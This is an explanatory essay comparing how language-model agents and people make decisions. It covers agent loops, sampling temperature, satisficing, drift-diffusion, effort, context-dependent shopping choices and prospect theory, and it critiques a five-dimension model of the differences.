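# How AI agents and people differ in decisions, speed and consistency

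## What is being compared, and a five-part model of the differences

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task over many steps. It can search the web, run code, fill in forms or place an order, using the result of each step in the next. Companies now give these agents work that people used to do, but most of the rules for checking that work date from when people did it. Whether those rules still fit depends on how agents and people differ in how they reach decisions, how fast they work, how consistently they act, and how well their actions match their statements.

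In *The Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argued that people and agents differ on five dimensions, and that agents are more orderly than people on each. The list is useful as a set of questions but much weaker as a set of findings, because its claims about agents rest on almost no measurement.

### The agent and its loop

The software developer Simon Willison resisted the word "agent" for years because people meant different things by it. He settled on a definition in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): a large language model (LLM) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

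The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process produces only text, so developers wrap the model in ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that supplies instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and permissions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The scaffold executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the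 model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Codex resends the history with every call because the server keeps no record of the job between calls. The agent's memory of what it has done so far is the text sent to the model, called the context. Every model has a context limit, and when a job approaches it, the scaffold compacts the history into a shorter version. An agent deep into a long task may therefore be working from a condensed history.

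The policy, written π(*a* | *c*), gives the probability of each possible next action *a* in a context *c*. At step *t* the agent draws an action *a*ₜ from π(· | *c*ₜ), the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the next context *c*ₜ₊₁ is *c*ₜ with *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ added at the end (until the scaffold compacts it). A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run. Because the scaffold controls what goes into *c*, the same network can behave quite differently in two scaffolds.

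### One purchase, done both ways

To show where people and agents differ, Zhang and colleagues divide an online smartphone purchase into six stages: confirming the target, gathering information, reasoning, deciding, executing and getting feedback.

A person starts thinking about buying a phone because the old one has become annoying or a new function appeals to them. Past experience narrows their options before they begin searching. They think it over, pick a favourite and order it, and how they later look back on the process affects their next purchase.

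The agent's errand starts with a prompt. The agent retrieves information about current phones, breaks down the user's needs in written intermediate steps, filters out the phones that fail them, and orders the best match through an API, an interface that lets one program operate another. Zhang and colleagues write that the user's feedback then serves as a reward, and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded actions more probable) improves the agent for next time. A developer might carry out that last stage later, using many such records. In the loop that Bolin describes, a purchase would be recorded in the context but would not change the network itself.

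Real agent purchases in late 2026 also involve a person. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for a small group of American subscribers on 13 November. According to a Polish trade report, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, the buyer checks the product, amount and card, then confirms with a face scan or fingerprint before the agent pays. In KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), retail analyst Emily Pfeiffer advises shoppers to think of the agent as a young child who is likely to misread the request.

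Few people let an agent pay for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it with transactions. The payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds.

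An experiment in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares people and agents more directly. Forty Americans shopped with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant. Each did two tasks, such as finding a $400 monitor with the highest possible resolution or an outfit for a summer wedding, and put the chosen item in the cart. The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each participant, an agent whose prompt described that person's background, shopping habits and daily routine, and gave it the same tasks.

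People and their agent twins opened their conversations in similar ways and took about the same number of turns (1.9 and 2.1 on average). But the twins clicked on more of the recommended products (1.9 against 1.2) and asked more of the suggested follow-up questions. The similarity between a person's sequence of actions and their twin's was 0.11, where 1 means identical. The person and the twin ended up with the same product in 1.3% of cases, or one of the 80 pairs. In another pair, the person chose an LG 4K monitor and the twin chose an MSI 4K monitor, and neither choice was a mistake.

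The participants shopped only once, so we can't tell how often they would have matched their own choices, and the 1.3% doesn't prove that agents choose in an alien way. The share of duplicate picks within each group may be more informative. It was 45% among the agents and 23% among the people. All the twins ran on one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a setting that keeps its outputs close to the most probable ones, so forty such agents are more like one shopper with forty briefs than forty separate shoppers.

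### The five dimensions

Zhang and colleagues call their scheme the Human-Agent Behavioral Disparity model. They built it to help software tell agents from people online, as part of a larger proposal that agents should supervise other agents. Its claims are these:

| Dimension | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision mechanism | Short of time, information and attention, they settle for an option that is good enough | Formal rules or data-driven models yield fully traceable, mathematically consistent decisions |
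| Execution efficiency | Response times vary with the state of body and mind | Hardware and the complexity of the algorithm fix the delay, so it is predictable |
| Intention–behaviour consistency | Slips of movement and conflicts between beliefs pull actions away from intentions | Actions comply strictly with the policy, and logs hold the whole chain of decisions |
| Behavioural inertia | They save effort on repeated tasks, sometimes at the price of adapting | Explicit objectives refine behaviour, and patterns stay rigorously consistent |
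| Irrational patterns | Systematic biases, such as leaning on the first number they hear | Reinforcement-learning agents maximise expected value and nothing else |

The column on people draws on established work, including prospect theory, the standard account of how people misjudge gains, losses and risks, and Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. All five entries in that column have citations in the original, but none of the five entries on agents do. The agent entries follow from the textbook definition of an algorithm, which a language-model agent only partly fits.

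A scaffold can log every prompt, output and tool call, so in one sense an agent's decisions are more traceable than a human shopper's. But the log records the order of events, not why the model's billions of numerical weights made one phone more probable than another. Consistency is also limited. In principle, the policy returns the same probabilities for the same context, but the agent samples its action from those probabilities, so two runs can take different actions. Their contexts then differ, and the probabilities may no longer match.

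Hardware largely determines how long a model takes to produce each token. But the number of tokens and tool calls a job takes depends on what the model produces along the way, so buying a phone might take five steps or fifty.

The claim about intention and behaviour means different things in the two columns. For people, it compares what someone meant to do with what they did. For agents, it compares an output with the function that produced it, and these always match unless the software has a fault. By that standard people are perfectly consistent too, since their own nervous systems produce their actions. Users want to know whether an agent's action matches the instruction or the plan the agent wrote earlier, and the definition of a policy doesn't settle either question.

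The five-part model's account of behavioural inertia confuses training with use. An explicit objective shapes the network while developers train it, but when the agent is shopping, it has fixed weights and a context. Testing is needed to find out whether those produce the same pattern when the user words the request differently. Rigid consistency is also not obviously the opposite of human inertia, because an agent that sticks to its pattern after the situation has changed has the same fault that the model ascribes to people.

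As for irrationality, Zhang and colleagues appeal to the recursion at the heart of reinforcement learning. In its standard form it is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of E[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)],

where the value *V* of a state *s* is the best that any action *a* can achieve in expected immediate reward *r* plus the value of the next state *s*′, discounted by a factor γ. An algorithm that solved this equation exactly would have no room for moods or for the wording of an offer. Language-model agents don't solve it. Developers first train the network to predict text, most of it written by people, and reward-based training then adjusts the result. Human biases have an obvious way in, and Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, cite a run of experiments in which language models reproduced them.

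One problem is that the five-part model uses "agents" to cover robots, rule-based software and learned models. Claims that hold for a program that follows fixed rules are then applied to one that samples from a neural network. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) drew a similar contrast, between heuristic people and rule-based machines, in an earlier draft of *When Should AI Follow?*, but they now call that framing "untenable". They point out that heuristics, or rules of thumb, have been central to artificial intelligence from the beginning, and that AI systems have computational limits of their own. Their sources include Herbert Simon, who wrote with Allen Newell in 1958 that intelligent machines use processes closely parallel to human problem-solving. Zhang and colleagues cite Simon only for the limits of people.

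Zhang and colleagues offer two cases from computer security, which they say "systematically validate" the model. One is a timing test on a single coding job. In the other, an agent called PentAGI attacked a deliberately vulnerable web server. It used two million tokens trying paths without direction and produced a working attack only after the researchers added structured prompts. Human engineers identified the server's software, looked up the known flaw for that version and wrote the exploit. The write-up doesn't state the number of participants or report any repeat runs. It also attributes the same figure, 500,000 tokens of structured prompting, to the agent in one passage and to the humans in another.

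Even taken at face value, the case fits the model poorly, because an agent that uses two million tokens on undirected search does not look like a pure maximiser of expected value. Neither case measures whether an agent repeats itself, keeps to its stated plans or resists bias. All five claims about agents therefore remain hypotheses, but they are useful ones because each is definite enough for an experiment to refute.

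### What makes a comparison fair

Such an experiment needs human participants. Many tests of "human-like" AI only compare a model's answers with an answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave questions from nine such tests to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive remarks, they agreed only 45% of the time, slightly worse than coin-flipping, so a model with a perfect score on that task would answer very differently from people.

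The participants should also suit the task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims that machines had overtaken people at understanding language, asks researchers to train and pay participants properly, given how much effort goes into tuning the machine. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) adds that a study should name the population its participants represent, since American volunteers on a survey site don't represent people in general. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part and how the human test differed from the AI's.

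People also differ from one another, so the gap between an agent and a person should be measured against the gap between two people. *COGENT* (2026) describes an agent built to imitate computer users. Its sequences of actions were closer to those of real users (a distance of 0.511) than those of two rival agents were (0.595 and 0.612). The researchers then divided the gap between agent and human by the gap between one human and another on the same task. After this adjustment, the differences among the three agents were no longer statistically significant. The average ratios stayed above one, which means that all three agents still differed from people by more, on average, than people differ from one another.

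Agents and people should have the same task and, as far as possible, the same tools. Sun and colleagues matched the task well but the tools less well. Their participants saw the ordinary Amazon page, while the agents got a simplified text version and six possible actions, with no way to scroll. The people averaged 27.3 logged events per session and the agents 10.3, but the browser extension that recorded the people also counted events such as scrolling and switching tabs, so the gap doesn't show that the agents were more efficient.

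Whether agents and people look similar or different also depends on the level at which their behavior is described. If one user clicks a Save button and another presses Ctrl+S, their inputs differ but their method is the same. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels recorded sessions at four levels, from single inputs up to goals. Agents and people look more alike in their methods than in their clicks, although the agents show fewer of the corrections and recoveries that are common in human sessions.

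One run of one model shows very little about how AI agents behave. Repeated runs are needed to distinguish a stable tendency from chance, and several models are needed to distinguish a trait of agents from a quirk of one product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used both in a mock online shop, with 500 randomised product pages per category and models from three companies. All three favoured products in the top row, but the column they favoured differed between models.

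Their study is also the best argument for stating the exact model version. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row of the page to the top. The product's name was the same apart from the word "preview", and a retailer relying on the earlier result would have had the preference backwards. Most experiments on agents use models that their developers have since replaced. The direction of an effect may carry over to newer models, but its size probably won't.

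Even a well-controlled comparison that finds a gap between agents and people may not show what causes it. Zhang, Zhang and Sun suggest varying the agent's prompt, role and objectives. If the gap persists, it probably comes from the network or its training. If it changes, the set-up is the more likely source, and a different prompt might remove the gap.

### Different from whom

"Agents differ from people" can mean that they differ from the average person, from an expert, or from the ideal rational chooser of economic theory, who ranks the options consistently and always takes the best one. Studies whose results seem to conflict often make different comparisons.

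*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares ten models with the average person, using experiments that have published human results. Where people had shown an effect in some direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. In one experiment, people switched their choice when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains, while the agents often took the certain option under both wordings. The agents failed to imitate people here, but they did better than people by the standard of rational choice, because a rational chooser would also ignore the wording.

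Allouah and colleagues compare agents directly with the rational chooser. In some of their trials, the products were identical except that one cost slightly less or had a slightly higher rating, so there was only one correct choice. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest item about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, failure rates ranged from zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71.7% for GPT-4o. The models that failed were not purely maximising. But no human shoppers took the same test, and people overlook small differences too, so we can't tell from these trials whether an agent would shop better or worse than its owner.

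The engineers in the PentAGI case were experts, and an agent that loses to them might still beat most people who have never attacked a server. Ying and colleagues make a related distinction between human-level performance, which means matching people's scores, and human-like performance, which means matching their pattern of answers, doubts and errors. For a task with a correct answer, such as finding the cheapest of eight identical staplers, copying human errors would be pointless. The wedding outfit has no correct answer, so the only standard is the judgment of the person who has to wear it.

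## How an agent and a person arrive at a choice

In the five-part model, people settle for an option that is good enough, while agents calculate. To check that contrast, researchers have to look at what happens between seeing the options and acting on one. Engineers can write down most of an agent's procedure because they built it. Psychologists can only infer a person's procedure from choices, response times and some brain measurements, and they have built several models that explain different parts of that evidence.

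### From context to action

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow a customer-support agent through a single choice. A customer wants a refund, and the agent could look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask a question or refuse. The network first converts the context into a list of numbers, *h*, that condenses the text so far. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them:

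*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is a list of numbers the network learned for token *i*, and *b*ᵢ is a learned constant. The product is large when *w*ᵢ and *h* point in similar directions. Training fixes *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, but *h* changes with the context, so the same token can score high after one message and low after another.

Scores can be negative and don't add up to one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

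*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting outside the network. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum, which leaves

*p*₁/*p*₂ = exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*).

So the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their scores and on the temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, looking up the order scores 2.5 and escalating scores 1.35, a gap of 1.15. If those were the only two options, temperature would have this effect:

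| Temperature | Odds of looking up the order against escalating | Chance of looking up the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |

The network's scores are the same in all three rows. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the highest score.

At any other temperature, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. With the temperature at 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.76 and escalates if it is higher. About one customer in four would go to a human, even though the network scored looking up the order higher every time. This conflicts with the five-part model's claim that agents only maximise expected value.

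The example treats each action as one token, but a real tool call consists of many tokens. Its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

A reasoning model also writes intermediate steps before it acts. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model writes some reasoning and then a call that prints the file. The next prompt contains both, along with the file's contents. The model scores and draws reasoning tokens the same way as any others. These tokens join the context and so change *h*, which affects the action whether or not they describe the real cause of the choice.

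Economists also use the softmax formula, which they call multinomial logit, to describe how people choose among products or ways of travelling. Language model software computes the formula's exponentials, whereas economists use the formula to summarise observed choices, without supposing that shoppers do the calculation.

### Searching until something is good enough

Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956 for a search that ends at the first acceptable option. A person who wants a phone with a decent camera for under $500 looks at one phone after another and buys the first that qualifies. Satisficing explains why people stop before they have seen every option, and why the order in which they see them matters. Simon argued that people can't find the best answer to many real problems, because they lack the information or because nobody could do the computation. They can instead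 look for the best answer to a simplified problem or an acceptable answer to the real one.

The software doesn't satisfice when it scores tokens, since it scores the whole vocabulary every time. But the agent as a whole does search, opening product pages one after another until the model produces an order instead of another search. An agent that buys after reading three pages has behaved like a satisficer, although no developer wrote a threshold into it. Researchers could test whether the network contains anything like a threshold by varying the quality of the first few phones and recording when the search ends. Either way, the five-part model's contrast between satisficing people and calculating agents doesn't hold for a shopping agent, because the agent calculates as it searches and usually buys without seeing most of the shop's products.

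### Gathering evidence until one side wins

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, explains why close choices take people longer, which satisficing does not. In this model, a person choosing between two options takes in noisy evidence, and a running total of it moves towards one option or the other. The person commits to an option when the total reaches that option's boundary. The total's average speed, called the drift rate, is high when one option is clearly better and low when the options are close. A starting point nearer one boundary represents a bias towards that option. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, a large study of choices about money, treats the distance between the boundaries as a measure of caution.

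The evidence can also come from internal sources. In *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, people judged the colour of moving dots and also chose between foods. The researchers fitted the same kind of model to both tasks, on the assumption that the evidence about food was internal. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, proved that gradual accumulation is the best possible strategy for choosing by value under certain assumptions, provided that the boundaries move closer together over time. It is therefore not necessarily a human weakness, though it stops being optimal when those assumptions fail, for example when satisfaction doesn't rise linearly with reward.

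The mathematics links this model to softmax. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size, the better option wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*av*)),

where *a* is the distance between the boundaries and *v* is the drift rate. This is softmax for two options, with *av* in place of (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) uses the equivalence to show that a drift-diffusion model of learning contains the softmax model and adds response times to it.

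Caution in a person therefore has the same effect on the odds as a low temperature in a model. Doubling *a* can raise the chance of the better option from 76% to 91%, exactly as halving the temperature did for the support agent. But the person's average decision time, (*a*/2*v*) tanh(*av*/2), roughly triples in this example. Lowering the temperature takes the model no extra time but adds no evidence. The cautious person is more likely to be right because they have gathered more information. A lower temperature only makes the agent pick its top-scoring action more often, so if the network scored the wrong action highest, the agent will make that mistake more often.

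A model passes the context through the same number of layers to produce a single token whether the choice is easy or hard, so this step has no equivalent of a person taking longer over a hard choice. The length of the model's written reasoning is a better candidate for comparison with human thinking time. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues timed people on seven kinds of problem and counted the tokens that reasoning models produced on the same problems. They counted tokens because a model's speed in seconds depends largely on the hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

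Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlations from that study for the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and reached 0.97 across kinds. They then tested two open models from OpenAI on six of the seven kinds and again found positive correlations throughout, from 0.24 to 0.91. People were slower at sums that required carrying a digit when the sums were written in numerals, but not reliably slower when they were written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference.

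A similar match appears in judgments without a correct answer. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, people took 31% longer to choose between two posts that contained the same slur, and six models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence between the models' token counts and people's response times, although one model, o4-mini, did show one.

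Hu and Wang discuss critics who point out that reasoning models write at length even about 2 + 2. Another critic compares people and models to a bird and a car, whose performance could correlate even if they work differently. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this comparison. They claim that people and models both put more effort into problems that need it, which doesn't require the same underlying process.

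### Quick and deliberate choices

Dual-process accounts, which Daniel Kahneman made famous, distinguish fast, intuitive responses from slow, effortful thinking. They explain why people under time pressure give answers they would correct after a minute's thought. Psychologists disagree about whether these are two separate systems or two ends of a scale. The apparent counterpart in a model is the difference between answering at once and writing out reasoning first. But a model clearly does not have two systems, since the same network, sampled in the same way, produces both the reasoning and the answer.

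*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison. Players faced four buttons, one of which lit up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the 90% button. Forty-six people finished 100 games each, and the researchers gave language models a text version. Eight reasoning models played at both low and high effort, a setting some developers offer to control how much a model reasons.

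People and models at high effort both won about 60% of games, while a perfect player would win 67.8%. To explain the gap, the researchers kept each player's button presses but replaced the final answer with the best guess those presses allowed. The shortfall that remained came from pressing uninformative buttons, and the part that disappeared came from drawing the wrong conclusion. People were better at choosing buttons, losing 1.5 percentage points through their presses compared with 5.1 for the models. The models were better at drawing conclusions from the evidence, losing 2.9 points at that step compared with 5.8 for people.

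High effort cut the models' loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but their loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Without it, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The difference between high and low effort resembles that between a considered judgment and a first impression. In one game, the evidence shifted from favouring button C to favouring button A around the eleventh press. At high effort, the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, shifted towards A slightly later, while at low effort it stayed near C to the end.

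However, different things may trigger the extra thinking in people and models. A person tends to slow down when something seems odd or the stakes are high. For a model, a user or developer picks the effort setting, and training largely determines how the model uses it. Hu and Wang, who also tested GPT-OSS-20B, found that moving the setting from low to high barely changed the number of tokens used on arithmetic. They describe the setting as a ceiling on reasoning rather than a dial. The same setting had large effects in the button game, so its effect on a choice probably depends on the task.

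### A jar of jam and the weight of its price

The button game has a right answer. Most shopping doesn't, and there the question is how a chooser weighs one feature against another. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested models against a theory of human choice that Pedro Bordalo, Shleifer and two other economists published the same year. (This Sun is not the author of the digital-twin experiment.) In the theory, a shopper values an item as

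*u* = α_Q · quality − α_P · price,

where α_Q and α_P are the amounts of attention that the shopper gives to quality and price. These weights depend on context. The shopper first matches the situation to a type of past purchase, either hedonic (for pleasure) or functional (to get a job done). A hedonic purchase shifts attention to quality and a functional one shifts it to price.

Suppose a standard jar of jam costs $4 and has a quality of 5 out of 10, while a fancy jar costs $8 and has a quality of 9. In a farm shop, a shopper might give quality a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.4. Subtracting weighted price from weighted quality gives the standard jar a score of 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 and the fancy jar 5.4 − 3.2 = 2.2, so the shopper buys the fancy jar. In a convenience store, the same shopper might reverse the weights. The standard jar then scores 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 and the fancy jar 3.6 −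 4.8 = −1.2, so the shopper buys the standard jar.

A second chooser could make the same two purchases by keeping the convenience-store weights everywhere and adding a flat bonus of 1.6 to anything fancy in a farm shop. The fancy jar again scores 0.8 higher. Nobody could tell the two choosers apart by these purchases alone. But if the fancy jar's price rises to $9.50, the first chooser still buys it (1.6 against 1.4) and the second doesn't (−0.5 against −0.4). Different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so a test has to vary price and quality as well as context.

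An agent could also arrive at human-looking choices by copying people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. The prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money. The models still favoured Tenits afterwards. These are old models, but the result shows that a model can pick up a preference from a report of human behaviour without any human reason behind it.

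For the jam experiment's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote descriptions and prices for 100 products, each in five versions from budget to luxury. Pairing neighbouring versions in both orders gave 800 choices between a standard and a premium item. Each appeared once with a neutral sentence and ten times with a cue, one hedonic and one functional for each of five types. For a chef's knife they looked like this:

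| Type of cue | Hedonic version | Functional version |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase trigger | Curious, and considering an upgrade | Old knife worn out, wants a replacement "without overpaying" |
| Retail setting | Curated shop page with staff notes on quality | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment source | Gift card, with any unspent money kept | Bank account, with any unspent money kept |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
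| Reasoning frame | How the knife would improve cooking | How to complete the purchase |

That makes 8,800 questions. Another 88,000 raised the premium item's price in steps, up to double, and 44,000 varied its quality slightly, for a total of about 140,000 trials. The 12 models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and several smaller open Qwen and Gemma models.

All 12 models chose the premium item more often with hedonic cues than with functional ones, as people do. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it with hedonic cues. Treating the knife as a reward had the largest effect, a 248% increase over the functional version, and paying by gift card had the smallest, a 36% increase. Most of the gap arose because functional cues made the models less likely to choose the premium item, which they already tended to prefer when the sentence was neutral.

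Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov measured the weights on price and quality using the scores behind the choices of ten models. These scores weren't available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to the theory, a hedonic cue should make a chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, close to the 25% expected if the direction of each change were random. In 62%, only one of the two weights moved as predicted, and in 12% both moved the wrong way. No model showed the predicted pattern for all five types of cue. The retail cues produced it in six of the ten models, the most of any type, and the purchase-trigger cues produced it in none.

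The models' choices depended on price and quality. They picked the premium item 15 percentage points less often when its relative price doubled, and 44 points more often when its relative quality doubled. They also showed signs of the theory's first step, in which the shopper decides what type of purchase this is. When eight other shopping problems came before a neutral question, the models chose the premium item 49% of the time if all eight were functional and 74% if all eight were hedonic. Cues also changed more choices for products that are neither clearly fun nor clearly practical. A flat bonus could produce that last pattern too, because it would flip only close choices, but it can't explain why cues moved the underlying scores most when the model had been undecided.

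Larger models and models that reason first were not reliably less sensitive to context, though they should be if that sensitivity came from limited attention, as the theory partly holds for people. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Written reasoning didn't reduce sensitivity in any of the four Qwen 3 models and significantly increased it in two. It produced the human-like change in both weights in all four when the model was given the reasoning-frame cue, which comes close to stating how to think about the purchase. With the other cues, the effect of written reasoning was inconsistent.

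### Whether the mechanisms really differ

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. Their logic is sound in one respect, because a difference in behaviour is better evidence about mechanisms than a similarity. But it also requires a correct account of what people do, and theirs comes from the theory and earlier studies, not from human participants answering these questions. There is therefore no human figure to compare with the 26%, and people given the same five types of cue might also fall well short of 100%. The researchers acknowledge both points and say that their conclusion holds to the extent that the theory describes people accurately. Shleifer also helped to write that theory, so a test by economists with a rival theory would be welcome.

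Earlier studies of people support some parts of the prediction more strongly than others. Consumer researchers have found that people's price sensitivity depends on the occasion, which the models didn't reliably reproduce. But the human finding doesn't establish that both weights move together in people for all of these cues.

Unlike the shoppers in the theory, the models were also advising someone else, because each question ended by asking which option "I" should choose. A customer who mentions a worn-out knife and not wanting to overpay has indicated what kind of knife to recommend, and a good shop assistant would use that information. A more capable model's greater sensitivity to these cues could therefore mean that it understands customers better. The gift-card cue had the smallest effect. It is the cleanest test, because the customer keeps any unspent money either way, so the source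 of the money shouldn't matter.

Even a real difference in the weights might come from different experience rather than a different decision process. Two people who categorise purchases the same way could respond differently to a farm shop if one of them grew up on a farm. A network trained on product reviews and advertisements has very different past cases to draw on than a person who has spent money, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those cases from the effect of a different way of deciding.

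The results support only the narrower conclusion that these models respond to context in the same direction as people, and that most of them don't do it by shifting attention from price to quality as this theory describes. A retailer that cut the price of its fancy jam based on simulated shoppers could therefore misjudge how many real customers would switch. Offering a few hundred people the same knives and toothbrushes, with the same steps in price, would show how large the error is.

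## Risk, framing and bias in the choices made

Many choices have uncertain outcomes. A refurbished phone may fail within a month, and a cheap flight may arrive too late for the connection. Researchers often study such choices with gambles, because they can set the odds and payoffs and calculate which option pays more on average. They can therefore use gambles to test Zhang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement-learning agents "exclusively maximize expected value".

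### One gamble, valued two ways

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many plays. An 80% chance of winning $5,000 has an expected value of 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000, so someone who maximises expected value chooses the gamble over a certain $3,500, but many people prefer the certain money. If the same amounts are losses, the maximiser accepts the certain loss of $3,500 because the gamble loses $4,000 on average, while many people gamble in the hope of losing nothing.

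Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain patterns like these. It replaces each amount of money with a subjective value and each probability with a decision weight. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, use these formulas for a gain *x* with probability *p*:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^σ

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

When σ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The values that best fitted the human participants in the experiment were σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.79. With those values, $5,000 is worth 1,652 and $3,500 is worth 1,212, while the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.73. The gamble is then worth about 1,200, slightly less than the certain money. For losses, every sign flips, so the gamble is worth slightly more than the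 certain loss.

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, meaning a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. Loss aversion can't explain a choice between two losses, because λ multiplies both. It matters when a single gamble can bring either a gain or a loss, such as a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5. The toss earns 50 cents on average, but a person who weighs losses more than about 1.2 times as heavily as gains will refuse it. Psychologists disagree about whether most people weigh losses that heavily. Yechiam and Tarabeih use three recent meta-analyses (pooled results of earlier studies), in which the average λ was 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07.

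People judge gains and losses from a starting point, and the wording of a question can change that starting point. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to suppose they had been given $1,000 and could either take another $500 or toss a coin to win another $1,000 or nothing. Most took the $500. They also asked people to suppose they had been given $2,000 and must either lose $500 or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most chose the toss. Both questions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so the switch is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by how the options are described.

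### Twenty models and 360 people

Ge and colleagues gave three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 Americans.

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair of options appeared both as possible winnings and as possible losses. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the player to infer the odds. For the models, the researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical one. This came to 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

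They then compared how often each model and the human group as a whole picked a given option in each version of the questions. A correlation of 1 means two choosers' rates rise and fall together from question to question, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers also included an imaginary chooser, *economicus*, that always takes the option with the higher expected value.

Of the seven frontier models, the three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with economicus ranging from 0.86 to 1. The other four were conversational models, which developers tune for dialogue and which answer without a long written reasoning stage. Their correlations were below 0.5, and the human group's was 0.14.

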